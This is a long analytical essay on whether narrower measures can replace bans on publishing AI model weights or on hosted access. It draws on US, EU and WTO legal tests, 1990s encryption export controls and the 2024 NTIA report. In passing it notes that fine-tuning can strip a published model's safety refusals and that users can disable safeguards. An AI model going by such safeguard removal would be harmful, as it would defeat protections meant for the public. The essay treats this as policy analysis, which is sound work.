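# Whether narrower measures can replace broad bans on open-weight AI models or access to hosted ones

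## The question, the legal tests and how added protection is measured

Training an AI model produces a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, and anyone who has the file can run the model. Developers offer models to the public in two main ways. Some publish the weights, making the model "open-weight". Anyone can then download, run and modify it, and nobody can recall it. Others offer hosted access, where the weights stay on the provider's servers and people use the model through an app or a programming interface (API). The provider can monitor these users or cut them off.

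Governments worried about harm from either kind have blocked AI services, ordered models offline and debated forbidding the publication of weights. Such a measure is a broad ban if it stops everyone, or a very large class of people, from publishing weights or accessing a model, whatever their purpose. Each time, somebody has argued that a narrower measure would protect the public as well with fewer drawbacks. A narrower measure targets the same harm but leaves most lawful release or use in place.

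That answer is a claim about quantities, though people seldom argue it that way. Whether it is right depends on how much misuse the ban and the narrower measure would each stop, and often nobody knows either figure well. Courts have heard claims like this for decades, about pornography, cigarettes and asbestos among other things, and most of their disagreements also apply to AI.

### What publication gives up

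A provider that hosts its model can check who its users are, filter inputs and outputs, look for patterns of abuse, close accounts and replace a faulty version for all users. The usual precautions for moderate risks depend on this control over the interface, which the provider loses by publishing the model, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. Users can also remove protections built into the published model. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, can add abilities or remove its trained refusals, and a small number of harmful examples can be enough.

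Developers cannot reverse the release of a model's weights. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which deters many casual users, but a determined person can still find a copy elsewhere. Licence terms are not much more effective. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites Meta's open-weight models, which the Chinese military allegedly used although the licence forbade it.

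Hosted and open-weight models differ less sharply than this suggests. Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which can also override its safeguards. Thieves could steal a hosted model's weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025. A rival can copy part of a hosted model's ability by distillation, which means training a weaker model on its outputs. Retraining the largest open-weight models takes so much computing power and skill that few people can do it, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse at the frontier to concentrate among well-resourced actors. But one such team can strip the safeguards and republish the modified model for everyone else.

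With hosted access, a government can try a narrower measure, watch whether it works, and shut the model off later if it does not. A ban on publishing weights does little unless it comes before publication, so the government has to choose before anyone has seen whether the narrower measure works.

### The narrower measures

The alternatives act at different points between training and harm. A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data or add safeguards, which are technical protections against misuse such as refusal training or a filter on inputs and outputs. It can also release a capable model only to users it has vetted (trusted access) or to more users in steps (staged release). Governments can control a chokepoint, a step that misuse must pass through, such as buying synthetic DNA or renting computing power. They can also ban a harmful use without banning the model,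 stop their own agencies from buying a product (a procurement ban), or make somebody liable for the damage.

Only some of these measures still work after a developer publishes the weights. Trusted access ends once the weights are public, and anyone running the model can leave out the filters around it. Gaps in the training data carry over to the published model, and chokepoints, bans on a use and liability don't depend on the developer's servers. Developers can also combine measures over time. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI, citing dual-use risks, first let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model, then opened broader access, including the API, and published the weights last.

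How well any of these measures works is mostly unknown. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful examples from training data can be ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as adding defences afterwards, but a user can still supply the missing knowledge in a prompt or through a search tool. They find little concrete evidence that measures outside the model, such as DNA screening, are effective in an AI setting. Claims that a chokepoint would protect as well as a ban therefore usually rest on a guess about how well one of the two works.

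### The legal tests

In the United States, the legal test depends largely on whether a law burdens speech. Where no fundamental right is at stake, courts require only a rational basis, and a better alternative does not make the law invalid. Whether publishing weights counts as speech is disputed. If it does, two tests could apply.

The stricter test, strict scrutiny, normally applies to laws that restrict protected speech because of its content. It requires the government to use the least restrictive means, which is the option that burdens speech least among those that achieve its aim. The leading example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), on the Child Online Protection Act. Under the act, commercial websites faced a $50,000 fine and six months in prison for posting material harmful to minors, though checking visitors' ages was a defence. The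 law's opponents proposed filtering software for parents as an alternative. The Court held that such a law cannot stand if a less restrictive alternative would be "at least as effective", and that the government has the burden of proving the alternative is less effective.

The evidence in the case was thin. A commission set up by Congress had scored server-based filters at 7.4 for effectiveness and credit-card checks at 5.5. One witness thought that 40% of the harmful material came from abroad, where filters could block it but the act did not apply. Nobody had shown how often filters failed. Congress was free to make protecting children its aim, but the Court judged the act by what it would achieve in practice, including against foreign websites, and on that record the government was likely to lose.

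A court can accept a narrower alternative that is not yet working. In *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000), the choice was between restricting sexual cable channels for everyone and blocking them for households that asked. Few households had asked, but according to the case summary in the Pepperdine School of Public Policy's *Constitutional Law Cases*, the Court still accepted that blocking could be effective if cable companies publicised it properly. This favours narrower measures, because it lets a court compare an existing ban with an improved version of the alternative.

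Intermediate scrutiny is easier for a government to satisfy. It requires narrow tailoring, which means a measure may not burden substantially more speech than necessary but need not be the mildest option. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2025) applied this test to uphold a Texas law that makes certain pornographic websites verify age. The challengers again proposed filters, but the Court said the law would stand even if filters were equally or more effective, because the legislature may choose both the method and how far to pursue its goal. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) notes that the two laws placed similar burdens on adults, but that in *Paxton* the Court applied a less stringent test and reached the opposite result. The majority applied the milder test because adults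 in Texas could still reach the material after proving their age, whereas it read the Child Online Protection Act as an outright ban. Justice Kagan, dissenting, would have asked whether Texas could do as well with less interference.

Laws can still fail intermediate scrutiny. In *McCullen v. Coakley*, a 2014 U.S. Supreme Court case about buffer zones around abortion clinics, Massachusetts had to show that measures burdening substantially less speech would fail, "not simply that the chosen route is easier", and it lost because it did not. The word "substantially" largely reconciles this with the Texas ruling. A slightly milder option does not defeat a law, but a much milder one that the government never seriously tried may.

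European courts address this question as one step of a test called proportionality. A judge asks whether a measure pursues a legitimate aim and can advance it, then whether a milder measure would do (the necessity step), and finally whether the burden is out of proportion to the gain. In the 2015 Scotch Whisky case, on Scotland's minimum price for alcohol, the EU's Court of Justice let the member state choose its level of health protection and required it to justify the measure. The minimum price would have failed the test if a tax could protect health as effectively with less effect on trade. But the government did not have to prove that no other conceivable measure could work as well.

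The European Court of Human Rights, which reviews whether a restriction is "necessary in a democratic society", gives states even more room when they legislate by general rule. In 2013 it upheld a British ban on political advertising in broadcasting, saying that the central question was whether Parliament had stayed within its margin of discretion, and that the existence of less restrictive rules did not decide the matter. British judges ask whether the state could have used a less intrusive measure without "unacceptably compromising" its objective, a test Lord Reed set out in *Bank Mellat*, also in 2013. Under that wording, an alternative that protects nearly as well could still qualify.

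The GATT, the World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty on trade in goods, makes an exception for measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health", as quoted in the WTO's *Analytical Index of the GATT*. Sutrisno, writing on Brazil's import ban on retreaded tyres, explains that a measure is "necessary" if it has a legitimate objective, contributes rationally to it, and has no reasonably available alternative that restricts trade less. Each country chooses its own level of protection, and the alternative must achieve that level. It must also be practicable, which excludes options that are merely theoretical or have prohibitive costs. In principle, the country that took the measure bears the burden of proof, according to METI, Japan's trade ministry. In practice, the complaining country must first name an alternative, and the defending country must then explain why it is inadequate.

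All these tests include some version of an equal-effectiveness condition, under which a narrower measure defeats a ban only if it protects as well, or nearly as well. Under intermediate scrutiny, a ban may survive even if such a measure exists.

The condition can count against a ban or in its favour, as two trade cases show. Thailand banned imports of foreign cigarettes, and in 1990 a panel found the ban unnecessary because labelling rules and a general ban on tobacco advertising could serve the same health aims. When France banned asbestos, Canada proposed controlled use instead. The WTO's Appellate Body upheld the ban in 2001 because France had chosen to halt the spread of asbestos-related disease, and controlled use would have let some of that spread continue.

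The asbestos case also shows that the result of the necessity test depends heavily on who sets the target. If a government may aim for zero risk, no narrower measure can match an effective ban, and the necessity step becomes a formality. Under proportionality, a judge can still find in the last step that the ban's burden is too great. American strict scrutiny limits the government by comparing the real effects of the measures, which is why foreign websites did so much damage to its case in 2004. Foreign websites matter for AI too, because a national ban on a model does little if people can download an equally capable one from them.

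### A worked example

Two quantities make the comparison precise. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. The best-known framework for estimating it, from 2024, has critics. Marginal protection is the harm a ban prevents beyond what the best narrower measure would prevent. The substitution share, *s*, links marginal risk and marginal protection. It is the fraction of misuse that would continue under a ban because equal capability is available elsewhere.

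The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose unrestricted release of a model leads to 100 units of expected harm, which is the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. A ban leaves a share *s* of this harm in place, so it prevents 100 × (1 − *s*) units. That amount is also the release's marginal risk, and no ban on the model can prevent more. The narrower measure is a chokepoint control that stops 30% of the harm from every route, whichever model the misuser has.

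With *s* = 0.6, the ban alone prevents 40 units and the control alone prevents 30, so the ban's marginal protection is 10. With *s* = 0.1, when few people can switch to another model, the ban prevents 90 and its marginal protection is 60. The two measures prevent the same amount at *s* = 0.7. Above that, the control prevents more because it also catches people who use other models.

| Substitution share *s* | Ban alone prevents | Control alone prevents | Gap | Both together prevent | Ban adds to the control |
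|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90 | 30 | 60 | 93 | 63 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 30 | 10 | 58 | 28 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 51 | 21 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | −20 | 37 | 7 |

*Invented numbers, in units of expected harm out of 100.*

The "Gap" column compares the ban with the control as alternatives, while the last column shows how much more harm the ban prevents when the control is already in force. At *s* = 0.6, the control cuts the harm from 100 units to 70, and adding the ban leaves 60% of those 70, which is 42, so the ban prevents 28 more units. Replacing the control with the ban would prevent 10 more. At *s* = 0.7, replacing the control with the ban prevents no additional harm, but adding the ban still prevents 21 more units.

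The justices split over this distinction in the filtering case. Justice Breyer, in dissent, wanted to compare filters alone with filters plus the act. He thought the act would add protection because filters let some material through, cost about $40 and depend on parents, while at least 5 million children were at home alone each week. *Less restrictive but equally effective alternatives* (2004), a commentary on the ruling from the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, accepts his logic without endorsing his conclusion. It argues that if the act and filters together shield children better than filters alone, the act is necessary for that extra protection, and a court that strikes it down should acknowledge giving up some protection for the sake of free speech.

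The majority had considered this point and rejected it. If a restriction only has to add something to what is already in place, the justices wrote, then "[a]ny restriction on speech could be justified". The example supports this reasoning, because adding a ban to the control always prevents something more unless *s* is exactly 1.

Both sides were partly right. Asking only what a ban adds on top of narrower measures would let nearly every ban through, while asking only what it adds when used instead of them leaves out a real loss of protection whenever the government could have had both. The government should weigh the 28 units against all the research, business and private use the ban would prevent, which the table doesn't include. Breyer also said that whether the act helped was an intermediate question, and that the final answer had to take account of burdens and alternatives. The WTO's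 Appellate Body took a similar approach to added protection in the Brazilian tyre case of 2007. It declined to treat other parts of Brazil's waste policy as substitutes for the import ban, because swapping one part for another would weaken the whole. Brazil still lost because exemptions made the ban discriminatory.

The figure of 28 is right only if the control stops 30% both of the people who would switch to another model and of those who would give up. That may well be false. If the control catches only amateurs, the same people a ban would discourage, then all 30 units it prevents are among the 40 that the ban prevents, and adding the ban gains just 10. If the control catches only people who would have switched, the ban adds its full 40. The true gain could be anywhere between 10 and 40, and nobody can say where without knowing who the misusers are. One measure can also change how people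 use another. The Volokh Conspiracy raised the possibility that the act would lull parents into switching their filters off, in which case filters alone might protect better than filters with the act. A government would make the same mistake if it banned a model and then neglected DNA screening.

### When the harm is rare and catastrophic

Expected harm is a fair summary when incidents are common and small. If the 100 units are a hundred frauds a year at one unit each, a control that stops 30% of them will reduce the annual count to about seventy, and a government can see this within a year or two and adjust its policy. The table would be the same if the 100 units were instead a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of a single disaster causing a million units of harm. But the chance of seeing no disaster over ten years would then be about 99.90% without the control and 99.93% with it, so a decade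 without a disaster would be almost no evidence about whether the control works or was needed. Özcan and colleagues make the related point that the absence so far of widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models is not evidence that they are safe.

Averages also hide which actors do the most harm. Suppose that ninety-nine of a hundred misuse attempts each do half a unit of damage and one, by a capable group, does 50.5 units. A control that blocks thirty of the small attempts stops 30% of attempts but only 15% of the harm. The same problem affects *s*. If the one dangerous group could easily use another model, a ban that discourages dozens of amateurs leaves the worst outcome as likely as before. For catastrophic risks, the relevant measure is the share of harm, which estimates based on incident counts will usually miss.

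Marginal risk is measured against what is already available, so each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can compound even when each one looks acceptable. In another invented example, ten releases that each raise the risk by 5% would together raise it by 63%. A regulator who assesses one model at a time will find a high substitution share each time, partly because of the models that earlier decisions allowed.

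Overestimating *s* is also harder to reverse than underestimating it. A government can lift a ban on publication if it later learns that *s* was high, though some years of lawful use will have been lost, but it cannot get published weights back if it learns that *s* was low. This supports delay or staged release when the possible loss is very large and better evidence is on its way. It is a much weaker argument for a permanent ban, because a ban without an end date gives up the benefit of later evidence.

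The burden of proof matters most here because there is always little evidence about a harm that has never happened. Under strict scrutiny, a lack of evidence on how well narrower measures work compared with a ban counts against the government. Under intermediate scrutiny, as in the U.S. Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*, judges defer to a legislature's reasonable predictions, so the same lack of evidence need not defeat the ban.

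## Encryption export controls in the 1990s, and whether model weights are speech

The closest American precedent for a ban on publishing weights is the control of encryption software in the 1990s. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The State Department classed encryption software as a munition, so an exporter needed a licence. In December 1996 President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption to the Commerce Department, which kept the licence requirement. Under its rules, posting encryption software on the internet counted as an export unless the publisher took steps to keep foreigners out, so an American who wanted to share a program online with other Americans could need the government's permission.

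The government feared that the spread of encryption would reduce the intelligence it could gather. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, quoted a senior State Department official who said that the more encryption products spread, the easier it would be for foreign intelligence targets, including terrorists and drug smugglers as well as armies, to hide information from the United States. Outsiders could not estimate the size of this loss because the agencies kept secret which messages they could read.

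### Foreign products

An encryption method is mathematics that fits on a few pages, and good mathematicians live in many countries. In June 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of them with strong encryption. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free e-mail encryption program called PGP, and copies soon turned up abroad. Customs officials investigated him for three years and brought no charges. The Commerce Department's rules did not restrict printed text, so in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned books of PGP's source code and rebuilt the program from them.

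The substitution share was therefore close to 1 for people who sought strong encryption. Many others just used whatever came with their browser or phone. American companies supplied much of that software, and the controls pushed them to ship weak encryption abroad. Most of the protection from the controls probably came from these users. How much useful intelligence they supplied is unknown, and careful targets, who presumably mattered most, had the most reason to switch.

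### Shorter keys, key escrow and notification

The government tried several narrower measures before it dropped most of the licence requirements. From 1992 it let companies export mass-market software after a quick review if the keys were no longer than 40 bits. Netscape therefore offered its browser with 128-bit keys at home and 40-bit keys abroad. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for an intelligence agency to try them all. Each extra bit doubles that number, so a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many.

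This exception let companies sell abroad and still left the agencies able to read the messages, but other people could read them too. In 1995 a French researcher with about 120 computers broke a 40-bit Netscape message in eight days, and in January 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. The government had by then agreed to let companies export 56-bit keys if they promised to build in a way for officials to recover them. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values as a 40-bit one, but in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found one in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. As computers got faster, any key short enough for the agencies to break was also short enough for thieves to break, so the limit put lawful users at increasing risk.

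Key escrow was meant to avoid this trade-off. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls with a strong 80-bit key. Two government agencies would each hold half of a copy of the key and release it only with legal authority. If everyone had used the chip, it would have kept criminals out and preserved more government access than the export licences did. But it was voluntary, and foreign customers had little reason to buy a product that the American government could unlock. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could disable the part of the system that let officials find the key and still keep the encryption. Users of an open-weight model can similarly disable its safeguards and keep its capabilities.

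In January 2000 the Commerce Department dropped most of its restrictions on encryption exports. Companies could now export retail encryption products with keys of any length to nearly every country after a single technical review. Anyone could make encryption source code freely available without a licence or review, as long as they sent the government a copy of the code or its internet address.

Under a notification requirement, the agencies learn what is in circulation, which may help them a little, but the requirement does not keep strong encryption from anyone. It would fail the equal-effectiveness condition if the licences had still been preventing much harm. The episode was a win for a lighter rule over a ban, as it is often remembered, but the lighter rule did not protect as well as the licences had at their best. The government gave up a protection that had weakened and become more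 costly to American companies and their customers.

### What the courts said about code

Most of the arguments about weights now come from three rulings of this period. The rulings concern the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech under the US Constitution, and they depend on the distinction between source code and object code. Source code is the text of a program, which programmers write and read in a language such as C. Another program translates that text into object code, the string of ones and zeros that a computer runs.

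Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, devised an encryption method called Snuffle and described it in an academic paper, in source code and in plain English instructions. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export any of the three, and he sued. In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him by two to one. Judge Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The government had argued that source code, unlike a recipe or a blueprint, can directly control a machine. She answered that a computer cannot run source code until it is translated, and that even some "direct functionality" would not remove its protection as expression.

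Judge Nelson dissented. He agreed that Bernstein used code to discuss ideas, but thought the great majority of people who downloaded encryption code just wanted to encrypt things. He took the exemption for printed code as evidence that the rules targeted working software, not ideas. The exemption made the rules easier to defend in court but less effective, since it had allowed PGP to be exported.

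On 30 September 1999, the court withdrew the panel's opinion in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case, but the January 2000 rules came out before they could decide it. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, notes that the opinion has no legal force, although other courts have cited it widely.

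Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department decided that four of his five programs fell under the controls. It let him export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code but said the electronic version would need a licence if it included controlled software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, and that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons under intermediate scrutiny. The government would have to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule would reduce them in a direct and material way.

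The government might have struggled to meet that requirement. Hundreds of foreign encryption products were on sale, so a judge might well have doubted that keeping a professor's teaching examples off the web would protect any intelligence source. But the court didn't apply the test. It sent the case back for reconsideration under the new rules, so *Junger* doesn't establish whether the old controls would have passed.

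The government fared better in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). The defendants had posted DeCSS, a program that unlocks the copy protection on DVDs, and a federal statute banned distributing such tools. The Second Circuit, the appeals court that covers New York, accepted that code can communicate something to programmers. But it found that the statute applied to DeCSS only because of what the program makes a computer do. The restriction was therefore "content-neutral", meaning it did not depend on any message, and only had to satisfy intermediate scrutiny.

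The judges then considered a narrower measure, which was to punish people who copied films illegally and leave the program alone. They agreed that the government could have done this, but upheld the ban on posting because intermediate scrutiny doesn't require the least restrictive option. They gave weight to the speed of copying, since one posting could make DeCSS available worldwide before a court could act. The defendants had not suggested a way to prevent this that would burden speech less.

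The trial judge set a narrower rule for links to other sites that carried DeCSS. He prohibited a link only if the people responsible for it knew the program was on the other site, knew it was illegal to offer, and linked to it in order to spread it. A broader rule would have deterred people from lawful linking. The Second Circuit upheld the order without deciding whether the Constitution required a rule this narrow.

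To defend a ban on publishing weights, a government would probably rely most on *Corley*, since it concerned a harmful function, unlimited copying and a rejected alternative. *Corley* conflicts with *Bernstein* less than it may seem to. Officials could refuse Bernstein a licence for almost any reason, while in *Corley* Congress had defined the prohibited tools in advance and a court had issued the order.

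### Prior restraint

The panel in Bernstein's case struck down the licences because they were a prior restraint, a government measure that stops speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts presume such measures unconstitutional, partly because a speaker who depends on an official's goodwill may keep quiet to preserve it. The panel cited a 1996 National Research Council study in which encryption vendors said they had good reason to suppress public complaints about the export process, because the people running it could refuse their next application.

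*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of the legal risks of restricting AI, separates two kinds of prior restraint. The classic kind prohibits publication outright. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War because the government had not shown that publication would do "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. A prohibition can occasionally pass this test. In 1979 a district judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article said to explain how to build a hydrogen bomb. That restraint became pointless once a newspaper published a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case.

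The other kind is a licensing system, under which people may publish only if an official approves. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them, sets out three safeguards for such systems. The censor may delay publication only for a short, specified period. A court must be able to review the decision quickly. The censor, rather than the speaker, must go to court and prove that the material should be suppressed.

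The encryption rules met none of the requirements. Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, but referred applications had no deadline. Applicants who lost could appeal within the department, which had to answer "within a reasonable time", and no court could review the outcome. The only standard was whether an export was consistent with national security and foreign policy interests, a standard the Ninth Circuit panel considered hardly better than no limit.

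Mark and Scher think a licensing system for open release or API access could survive if it had clear standards as well as the *Freedman* safeguards, and that an outright moratorium would be riskier. If a court regarded the system as a neutral rule about the time, place and manner of speech, it might not require the safeguards. *Freedman* limits how a government decides but does little to limit how often it refuses. A licensing office could meet every deadline, win in court and still block most releases. The procedure suits one narrower measure well: a short, fixed hold before publication while the government tests a model. But the government would have to prove that the model is dangerous before anyone outside has used it, which would be difficult.

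### The dispute over weights

No court has decided whether weights are speech. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that in general they are not. He says programmers exchange source code to explain things to one another, whereas weights mostly tell a machine how to produce an output, and even a skilled engineer can't read them. He borrows an example from another law professor, Orin Kerr. Handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but if that made padlocks speech, the First Amendment would cover everything. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) also classes the sharing of weights as conduct.

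*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) reaches the opposite conclusion, though only about language models. Paradis distinguishes the algorithms that run a model, which are instructions, from its weights, which are data. The weights encode a large body of human writing, and he compares the developers' selection and weighting of that writing to editing. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court treated a curated compilation of other people's speech as expression, even when software does the curating. He also thinks it doesn't matter that people cannot read weights, since nobody can read the pits on a CD or the raw data of a digital photograph either. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC, and he considers that difference an idea the model's maker has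 expressed.

Mark and Scher rank the two components in the opposite order. They argue that the First Amendment probably protects algorithms, which engineers write in readable text and discuss, but probably not weights, which are closer to object code. They overstate *Bernstein* when they cite it as having rejected protection for object code. The panel limited its ruling to source code and, as Rozenshtein notes, expressly declined to decide about object code. A note accompanying Mark's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), another version of the project, describes the work as a starting point outside the supervising team's expertise.

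The disagreement is about whether a court looks at what the weights contain or how people use them. Paradis is right that being unreadable can't be enough to lose protection, since films on DVD would then lose it too. But a DVD player reproduces the film its director made, while a language model produces text that nobody selected. The model can also produce arguments for either side of a question, and it can lose its maker's point of view when somebody else fine-tunes it. Paradis accepts that models are unusual in roughly this way but replies that the difference doesn't matter under existing doctrine. That may be true, but judges developed the doctrine without such a case in mind.

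A court could also avoid deciding whether weights are speech. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a limit on transmitting weights targets the dangerous things they make possible, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such limits even for source code. On that reasoning, which follows *Corley*, a ban would face intermediate scrutiny at most. This seems the most likely result if a court finds some expression in the weights, but it is not certain, because a law has to define which models are dangerous. Mark and Scher warn that if the test is whether a model will write instructions for a biological weapon, a court could decide that the law depends on content and apply strict scrutiny.

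Even if weights are not speech, the people who use a model may have rights of their own. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) argues that the First Amendment protects a model's outputs because Americans have a right to receive information from any source. It relies partly on *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the U.S. Supreme Court refused to make a bookseller liable for every book in his shop, because he would then stock fewer books and the public would have less to read. A restriction on an AI developer could similarly reduce what the public can read.

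Rozenshtein allows that people may have a right to use a model, just as the government couldn't ban the sale of a video game merely because it comes as object code. He answers that most people use hosted models and don't need the weights. That answer works for a ban on publication only if hosted access stays open, so it can't defend an order that takes a hosted model offline. On this argument, hosted access may have stronger legal protection than published weights, although it is easier to reverse. When the US government issued such an order in June 2026, *Gov't hits kill switch on Anthropic!* (2026), in the free-speech newsletter The Eternally Radical Idea, called it "a prior restraint or a licensing system".

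### What each answer means for a narrower measure

Suppose Congress prohibited publishing the weights of any model that gives substantial help with biological weapons, and opponents proposed screening DNA orders instead. If weights are fully protected speech, the government would have to prove that screening would protect people less well than the ban. There is little evidence either way, so it could easily lose. Mark and Scher are more hopeful for the government, citing *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). In that case, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful methods, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. They think biological weapons would fit that precedent better than an AI system escaping human control, which some judges may find too abstract.

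Under intermediate scrutiny, the government would have to show that release adds a real danger and that the ban reduces it. This would be much harder to show if anyone could download an equally capable foreign model. The option of screening instead would matter less because, as in *Corley*, a milder alternative would not be enough to defeat the ban.

If weights are not speech and the ban doesn't seriously limit what users can read or write, courts would apply only the rational-basis test, and the government could ignore the screening proposal. Supporters of screening could still take their case to Congress or the responsible agency. That could work, since encryption exporters got most of what they wanted from the Commerce Department without a final court judgment that the controls were unconstitutional.

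*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) treats it as unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing regime. Mark and Scher similarly advise policymakers to assume a high level of protection. Even someone who expects the government to win has a practical reason to agree. If a judge suspends a badly designed licensing system for a week, developers can publish weights in that week, and the government can't recall them by winning on appeal later. Deadlines and court review would reduce that risk and add only a modest burden.

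### Where encryption and AI models differ

Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. The Ninth Circuit panel remarked that phones, e-mail and card payments had left people unusually exposed, and that secure encryption might restore some of their lost privacy. Controls on encryption therefore made ordinary people less secure to help spies gather intelligence. A capable AI model can give its user the means to attack someone else, for example by finding a flaw in a hospital's software. Publishing such a model could therefore cause greater and more direct harm than the loss of some intercepted messages. But the hospital can use the same model to find and repair the flaw first. Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends on which of the model's abilities is involved and how quickly defenders act, so each kind of misuse has to be assessed separately.

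Leading AI models are also harder to reproduce than encryption software was. One graduate student could invent Snuffle, and a volunteer could carry PGP across a border in a book and scan it. Retyping billions of weights from paper is impractical, and training a leading model from scratch takes a lot of money and computing power. A ban on publishing weights could therefore hold better than the encryption controls did, as long as no developer abroad publishes an equivalent. In 1999 the researchers in Washington had to survey hundreds of encryption products from 35 countries to measure foreign availability. For a leading AI model, a government would need to check only a handful of developers, but it would have to keep checking, because a single foreign release could quickly remove most of the ban's protection.

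## The US decision in 2024 and 2025 not to restrict open weights

The Commerce Department gave up most of its encryption controls in January 2000. It faced a similar choice about AI in October 2023, when President Biden directed it by executive order to report on models with widely available weights and recommend a policy. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the department's agency for telecommunications and internet policy, asked for public comments, received 332, and published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July 2024.

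The order concerned "dual-use foundation models", which are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten security or public health, for example by making it much easier for non-experts to build biological weapons. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

### Restrict, leave alone or monitor

NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the chapter on policy options, covers very different restrictions, including a ban on distributing weights, export controls, licences for companies that receive weights, and compulsory staged release. NTIA thought restrictions might make biological weapons harder to design and acquire, especially if they covered models trained on biological data. They might also keep rival states from building on American work. But outsiders would find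 it harder to examine the models, safety research would slow down, and investment and researchers might move to more permissive countries. US restrictions would also not remove the risks if other countries able to build such models let developers publish them. NTIA expected targeted restrictions to have smaller drawbacks than broad ones.

A targeted restriction still has to cover the models used to cause harm. NTIA pointed out that people use open-weight models well below 10 billion parameters to make sexual images of children and of adults who have not consented. It cited Stable Diffusion 3, a family of image generators with 800 million to 8 billion parameters. A ban on models above the order's size threshold would not have covered these models. Size also doesn't reliably indicate ability, because better training methods let small models match older, larger ones.

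The government could also have left developers alone, or encouraged openness with subsidies and procurement rules. Either approach would have burdened developers least and might have helped universities recover some of the role in AI research they had lost to companies. But officials would have learned less about new risks and been less able to prepare for them.

NTIA chose to monitor open-weight models and prepare to act. It concluded that there was not enough evidence to determine whether restrictions were warranted at the time, or to rule them out for the future. It told the government to support research, compel audits if necessary, and develop risk thresholds, then restrict access if the findings justified it. It also wanted officials to track how long open models took to match the capabilities of the leading closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. NTIA expected this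 to take months or years, so it regarded closed models as good indicators of what open models would later be able to do.

Monitoring protects people only if it leads to a restriction in time, so open models have to trail closed ones by longer than the government needs to notice a danger and respond. That delay may now be too short, since *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the capability gap has narrowed considerably. If open models follow closed ones after three months and a new restriction takes six, the restriction will come too late for the first dangerous release.

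The government probably lost little by holding off on restrictions in 2024. NTIA judged that no model, open or closed, helped people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons more than information on the internet already did. It considered the added risk of cyberattacks unclear. A ban would therefore have prevented little weapons-related misuse of the models then available. It would also have kept later, more capable models from being published in the United States, but nobody could say how much harm that would prevent.

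### What counts as added risk

NTIA counted only marginal risk, which it defined strictly by three conditions. The risk had to be greater with open weights than with closed ones. It had to exceed the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from AI models too small to meet the order's definition. And a future release had to add risk beyond that of the open models already in circulation. Because the comparison included small models, the image abuse they already made possible could not count against larger ones. NTIA admitted that current evidence made it difficult to assess whether any risk met all three conditions.

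The best-known framework for estimating marginal risk had appeared in February 2024. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, adapted it from threat modelling in computer security. The 25 authors included academics as well as employees of Meta and Hugging Face, which had an interest in open release. Their framework has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry out the misuse, how, and with what resources. A lone hacker works differently from a state agency.
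2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Criminals were sending targeted scam e-mails long before they had language models, for example.
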